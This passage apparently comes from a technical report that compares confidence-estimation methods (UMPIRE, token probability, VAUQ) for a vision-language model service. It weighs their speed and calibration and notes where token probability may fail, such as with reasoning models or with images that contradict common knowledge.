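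UMPIRE would be the better choice if the time limit were looser and a test confirmed its advantage over a single token probability. The low temperature in Lau and colleagues' comparison may have exaggerated that advantage. The company could label a few hundred answers and use them both to compare the two methods fairly and to fit a Platt curve.

Token probability would also be a weaker choice if the company switched to a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final word may then stop separating right answers from wrong ones. The same is true if many users send pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana, because the model can ignore the photograph and assign a high probability to a wrong answer. VAUQ did better on such pictures, but it would be too slow for this service.
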